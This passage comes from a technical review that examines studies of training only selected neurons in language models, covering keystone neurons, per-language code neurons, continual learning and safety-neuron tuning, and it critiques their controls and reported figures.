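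Both methods improved the smaller model's mathematics, and the keystone run improved it more. Full fine-tuning caused no forgetting on the other three tests, so the mask had none to prevent. Programming improved by 8–9 points with either method, although the training data was mathematics. Training may have taught the model something general, such as how to finish and format an answer.

The keystone method also did well on another task, classifying prompts as safe or unsafe. It raised the 8B model's accuracy from 71.5% to 82.8%, while full fine-tuning raised it to 75.7%. The 1B model's accuracy rose from 52.0% to 73.4% with the keystone method and to 69.2% with full fine-tuning. Because full fine-tuning worked here too, this is better evidence that training a few shared neurons is enough for a model to learn a task. Ji and colleagues don't report how this training affected the models' other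 abilities.

The paper attributes the results to how little the keystone weights moved. In the 8B model, they changed by an average of 5 × 10⁻⁸, compared with 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ for the same weights in full fine-tuning. This is hard to reconcile with the training settings. At the full learning rate, AdamW typically moves a weight by about 2 × 10⁻⁵ in a single step, 400 times the reported average, and the run lasted about 625 steps. The paper doesn't state the number format. If it was 16-bit, rounding could hide small updates, but it should have affected both runs, and full fine-tuning moved the same weights over 5,000 times as far.

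The reported average change may be so small because it included frozen weights. Keystone neurons make up 0.0072% of the rows and columns in the 8B model. If the average covered all rows and columns, the trained weights would have moved by about 7 × 10⁻⁴, further than in full fine-tuning. This would also fit the 1B model better, since its score on school mathematics rose by 21 points despite a reported change of only 3.2 × 10⁻⁸. If frozen weights were included, tiny weight changes can't be why other abilities survived.

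Another reason could be that keystone neurons are shared across tasks. A change that breaks them also breaks mathematics, which raises the training loss, so later steps tend to reverse it. Damage to a neuron that only French depends on doesn't raise the mathematics loss, so training doesn't tend to repair it. This is speculative, but it would mean that shared neurons are sometimes safer to train than specialised ones.

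The results suggest that a developer may not need to find task-specific neurons. Ji and colleagues didn't train random neurons for comparison, so the results don't show that keystone neurons are the best ones to train. Training 90 random neurons from the same matrices, and 90 mathematics neurons, would show whether keystone neurons have any advantage.

### Training for one programming language

The code study tested task-specific neurons directly by training Llama-3.1-8B on one programming language at a time and updating only the parts of the network associated with that language. Scores in the other four languages fell by an average of 2.6% of their starting values, compared with 7.0% when the model was trained with LoRA.

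It is unclear which weights the method trained. According to the description, it unfreezes every module that contains a selected neuron, such as a gate projection. But a single gate projection holds about 0.7% of this model's weights, more than the reported trainable share of 0.03–0.48%. The number of trainable weights also rises in proportion to the number of selected neurons, at about 8,000 per neuron. These figures fit a mask that limits training to the selected neurons' own rows or columns. That would make the experiment a closer test of neuron-level training than the description suggests.

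The neuron method often did well on the target language too. After Python training, the model solved 46% of the Python problems with the neuron method and 42% with LoRA, up from 36% before training. On JavaScript, however, LoRA raised the score from 38% to 52%, while the neuron method raised it only to 44%. LoRA may have caused more forgetting in that run because the model learned more.

The largest difference in forgetting came from C++ training, after which scores on the other languages fell by 16.4% with LoRA and 5.4% with the neuron method. But LoRA's C++ score stayed at 48%, so this was another baseline that failed to learn its target. After Go training, scores on the other four languages improved instead, by an average of about 3.1% with LoRA and 1.8% with the neuron method.

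All the scores differ by multiples of two percentage points, which suggests that each language had 50 test problems. If so, the neuron method leads by two problems in Python, and the average difference in forgetting is about one problem per language. The study used a single random seed and reports the same learning rate for all its fine-tuning runs. It did not include a run that trained randomly chosen neurons.

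Even training only a task's neurons caused substantial forgetting in some cases. Training the Python neurons lowered the model's score on Go from 48% to 38%, although its other weights stayed frozen.

### Learning one task after another

Forgetting is a particular problem in continual learning, because training on each new task can overwrite what the model learned from earlier ones. Leng and Xiong trained Llama-2-7B on sequences of tasks, updating only the current task's neurons each time. They scored each neuron by multiplying its output by the gradient of the loss. In their experiments on locating neurons, they counted the highest-scoring 10% of columns in the MLP matrices as the task's neurons.

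The table shows accuracy after training on the last task, averaged over all tasks and three task orders. A method scores well only if the model learns new tasks and stays accurate on old ones.

| Method | Standard benchmark | Eight-task benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| All weights, one task after another | 47.1% | 34.6% |
| LoRA, one task after another | 53.8% | 47.7% |
| O-LoRA | 76.1% | 71.6% |
| Each task's neurons | 71.3% | 70.0% |
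| Each task's neurons, reweighted | 73.3% | 72.0% |
| A separate model for each task | 77.2% | 84.5% |

Training only each task's neurons worked far better than training all the weights on one task after another. But O-LoRA did slightly better without locating any neurons. It keeps the low-rank changes for different tasks orthogonal, so that they interfere less. Much of the benefit may therefore come from giving each task its own part of the network, however the developer chooses that part.

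The reweighted version beats O-LoRA on the second benchmark by 0.4 points. When the model answers a question, this version scales each task's neurons by how similar that task is to the current one. This requires information about which task the question belongs to, which is often unavailable in ordinary use.

A useful control would give each task its own random 10% of the neurons. Two such selections would share only about 1% of all neurons, so they would keep the tasks apart better than located sets that overlap more than chance. Leng and Xiong didn't run this control on task sequences, but they did train random neurons on single tasks:

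| Neurons trained | Classification | Text generation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3 | 19.8 |
| Random 10% | 54.8 | 22.5 |
| Located 10% | 83.2 | 37.0 |

The located neurons did far better than the random ones here, but the random ones may have done badly because the learning rate was too low. Ten per cent of the MLP weights is over 400 million weights, and Xu and Zhang came close to full fine-tuning with far fewer random weights once they raised the learning rate.

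Overlap between tasks can help. When Leng and Xiong trained on some classification tasks and tested on others, accuracy rose as more of the trained neurons were also important for the test tasks. Training 10% of the neurons with 70% overlap gave 82.0% accuracy, compared with 81.4% for training 30% with 10% overlap. In such cases, a mask that excluded all shared neurons could block useful transfer.

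But tasks can also interfere with each other. When the researchers trained on three tasks at once, performance on those tasks peaked with 70% of the neurons trainable for classification and 50% for text generation, then declined as more were unfrozen. When they trained on a single task, performance kept rising as they unfroze more neurons. They attribute the difference to interference between the tasks.

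These experiments measure how much the model forgets earlier tasks in the sequence, but not whether it keeps the general knowledge and skills it had before the first task.

### Safety tuning

Safety tuning aims to make a model refuse harmful requests while keeping its other abilities. In *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) developed SN-Tune, which trains only "safety neurons". A neuron here is a row or column of a weight matrix, and it counts as a safety neuron if switching it off would change its layer's output by more than a set amount on every harmful question in a sample. These neurons hold about 0.5% of the model's weights and are mostly in the attention layers.

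Researchers disagree about how many safety neurons there are. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* finds about 5% by comparing activations, and Zhao and colleagues note that this method searches only the MLPs. Zhao and colleagues' own selection rule doesn't compare harmful questions with harmless ones, so it can also select neurons that matter for almost any text.

They trained the safety neurons on just 50 documents in which the model refuses a harmful question, using one pass through the data and a learning rate of 0.000001. The table compares SN-Tune with Circ-Break, an earlier method that trains a model to interrupt its own harmful outputs. The harmful score is the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded, averaged over direct requests and three kinds of adversarial prompt. General ability is the average accuracy on tests of knowledge, science and mathematics.

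| Model | Harmful, original | Harmful, Circ-Break | Harmful, SN-Tune | General, original | General, Circ-Break | General, SN-Tune |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 93.5 | 5.3 | 3.0 | 48.8 | 49.7 | 50.7 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 65.5 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 67.4 | 68.0 | 70.6 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 70.8 | 10.0 | 4.5 | 58.3 | 56.9 | 59.0 |

SN-Tune made all three models much safer without lowering their general scores. Llama-3's mathematics accuracy rose by 6.4 points, although the model was trained only on refusals. This gain probably reflects a change in how the model formats its answers, or noise. The paper gives Llama-3's general score after SN-Tune as 68.4, but the three test scores average 70.6.

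SN-Tune also worked on base models that had no safety training. Harmful scores fell from about 99–100 to 5.3 in Llama-2-7B, 13.5 in Llama-3-8B and 13.8 in Mistral-7B, and general scores stayed the same or rose slightly. Circ-Break barely helped these models, leaving harmful scores of 87.5–92.5. Circ-Break normally uses about 4,000 safety documents and a similar amount of ordinary text, so a small dataset may have put it at a disadvantage.

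Safety tuning is most likely to damage a model's ability to answer harmless questions that only sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. A model trained on refusals may start refusing these questions, but the general tests, which use multiple-choice questions and mathematics problems, would rarely detect this. The study also lacks comparisons with full fine-tuning on the same 50 documents and with training random neurons, so it can't show that the choice of neurons protected the general scores.

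Zhao and colleagues attribute the stable scores mainly to how few neurons they trained, but their test of longer training suggests that training only a few neurons isn't enough to keep them stable. After ten passes through the data, the base version of Llama-2-7B scored zero on both the harmful and general measures. It could no longer answer the test questions, even though most of its weights had never changed, so its harmful score of zero means little.

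Five passes at a learning rate of 10⁻⁷ left the model with a general score of only 3.2, while the standard run, with one pass at 10⁻⁶, left it with 31.6. This is puzzling because the five passes allow only about half as much total movement in the weights, so they should have done less damage. One of the reported settings may be wrong, or something other than the distance the weights moved may have caused the collapse.

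The study's most useful comparison looks at how later training for another purpose affects a model's safety. Zhao and colleagues first strengthened the safety neurons, then fine-tuned the models on school mathematics. In a second version, called RSN-Tune, they left out safety neurons that were also important for ordinary Wikipedia text.

| Preparation before mathematics training | Llama-2-7B-Chat, mathematics | Llama-2-7B-Chat, harmful | Mistral-7B-Instruct, mathematics | Mistral-7B-Instruct, harmful |
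|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no mathematics training | 16.8 | 0 | 43.7 | 36 |
| None | 26.5 | 41 | 63.4 | 79 |
| SN-Tune | 27.2 | 38 | 61.8 | 72 |
| RSN-Tune | 26.2 | 26 | 63.2 | 41 |

The mathematics gains were nearly equal, so the differences in safety can't come from some models learning less. Strengthening all the safety neurons helped only a little, while strengthening only those not shared with general text processing helped much more. Zhao and colleagues suggest that mathematics training changes the neurons that handle text in general, so the model loses any safety behaviour stored in them. Training shared neurons may therefore be a good way to teach a new skill, unless that skill has to survive later training. A control that strengthened the same number of random neurons would test whether the overlap with general text explains the difference.

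### Which comparisons come closest to a fair test?

None of these studies combines equal target gains, separately tuned learning rates and a random control. RSN-Tune meets the first condition. *Neuron-Guided Fine-Tuning* approximately meets it when comparing full fine-tuning with NeFT on school mathematics, where NeFT kept more of Qwen2.5-7B's general abilities. Full fine-tuning might have kept more of them at an earlier checkpoint, when its mathematics score matched NeFT's. But the two methods differed by only 1.3 points in mathematics, which seems too little to explain the 7-point gap on the general tests.

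That result supports training fewer weights, but it doesn't isolate the effect of choosing particular neurons, because the model learned much less mathematics when random neurons were trained. In a closer comparison by Gurgurov and colleagues, training random neurons improved translation almost as much as training language neurons but did more damage to general abilities. However, they didn't match the random neurons to the language neurons by layer or give them their own learning rate, so the result doesn't settle whether choosing particular neurons reduces forgetting.
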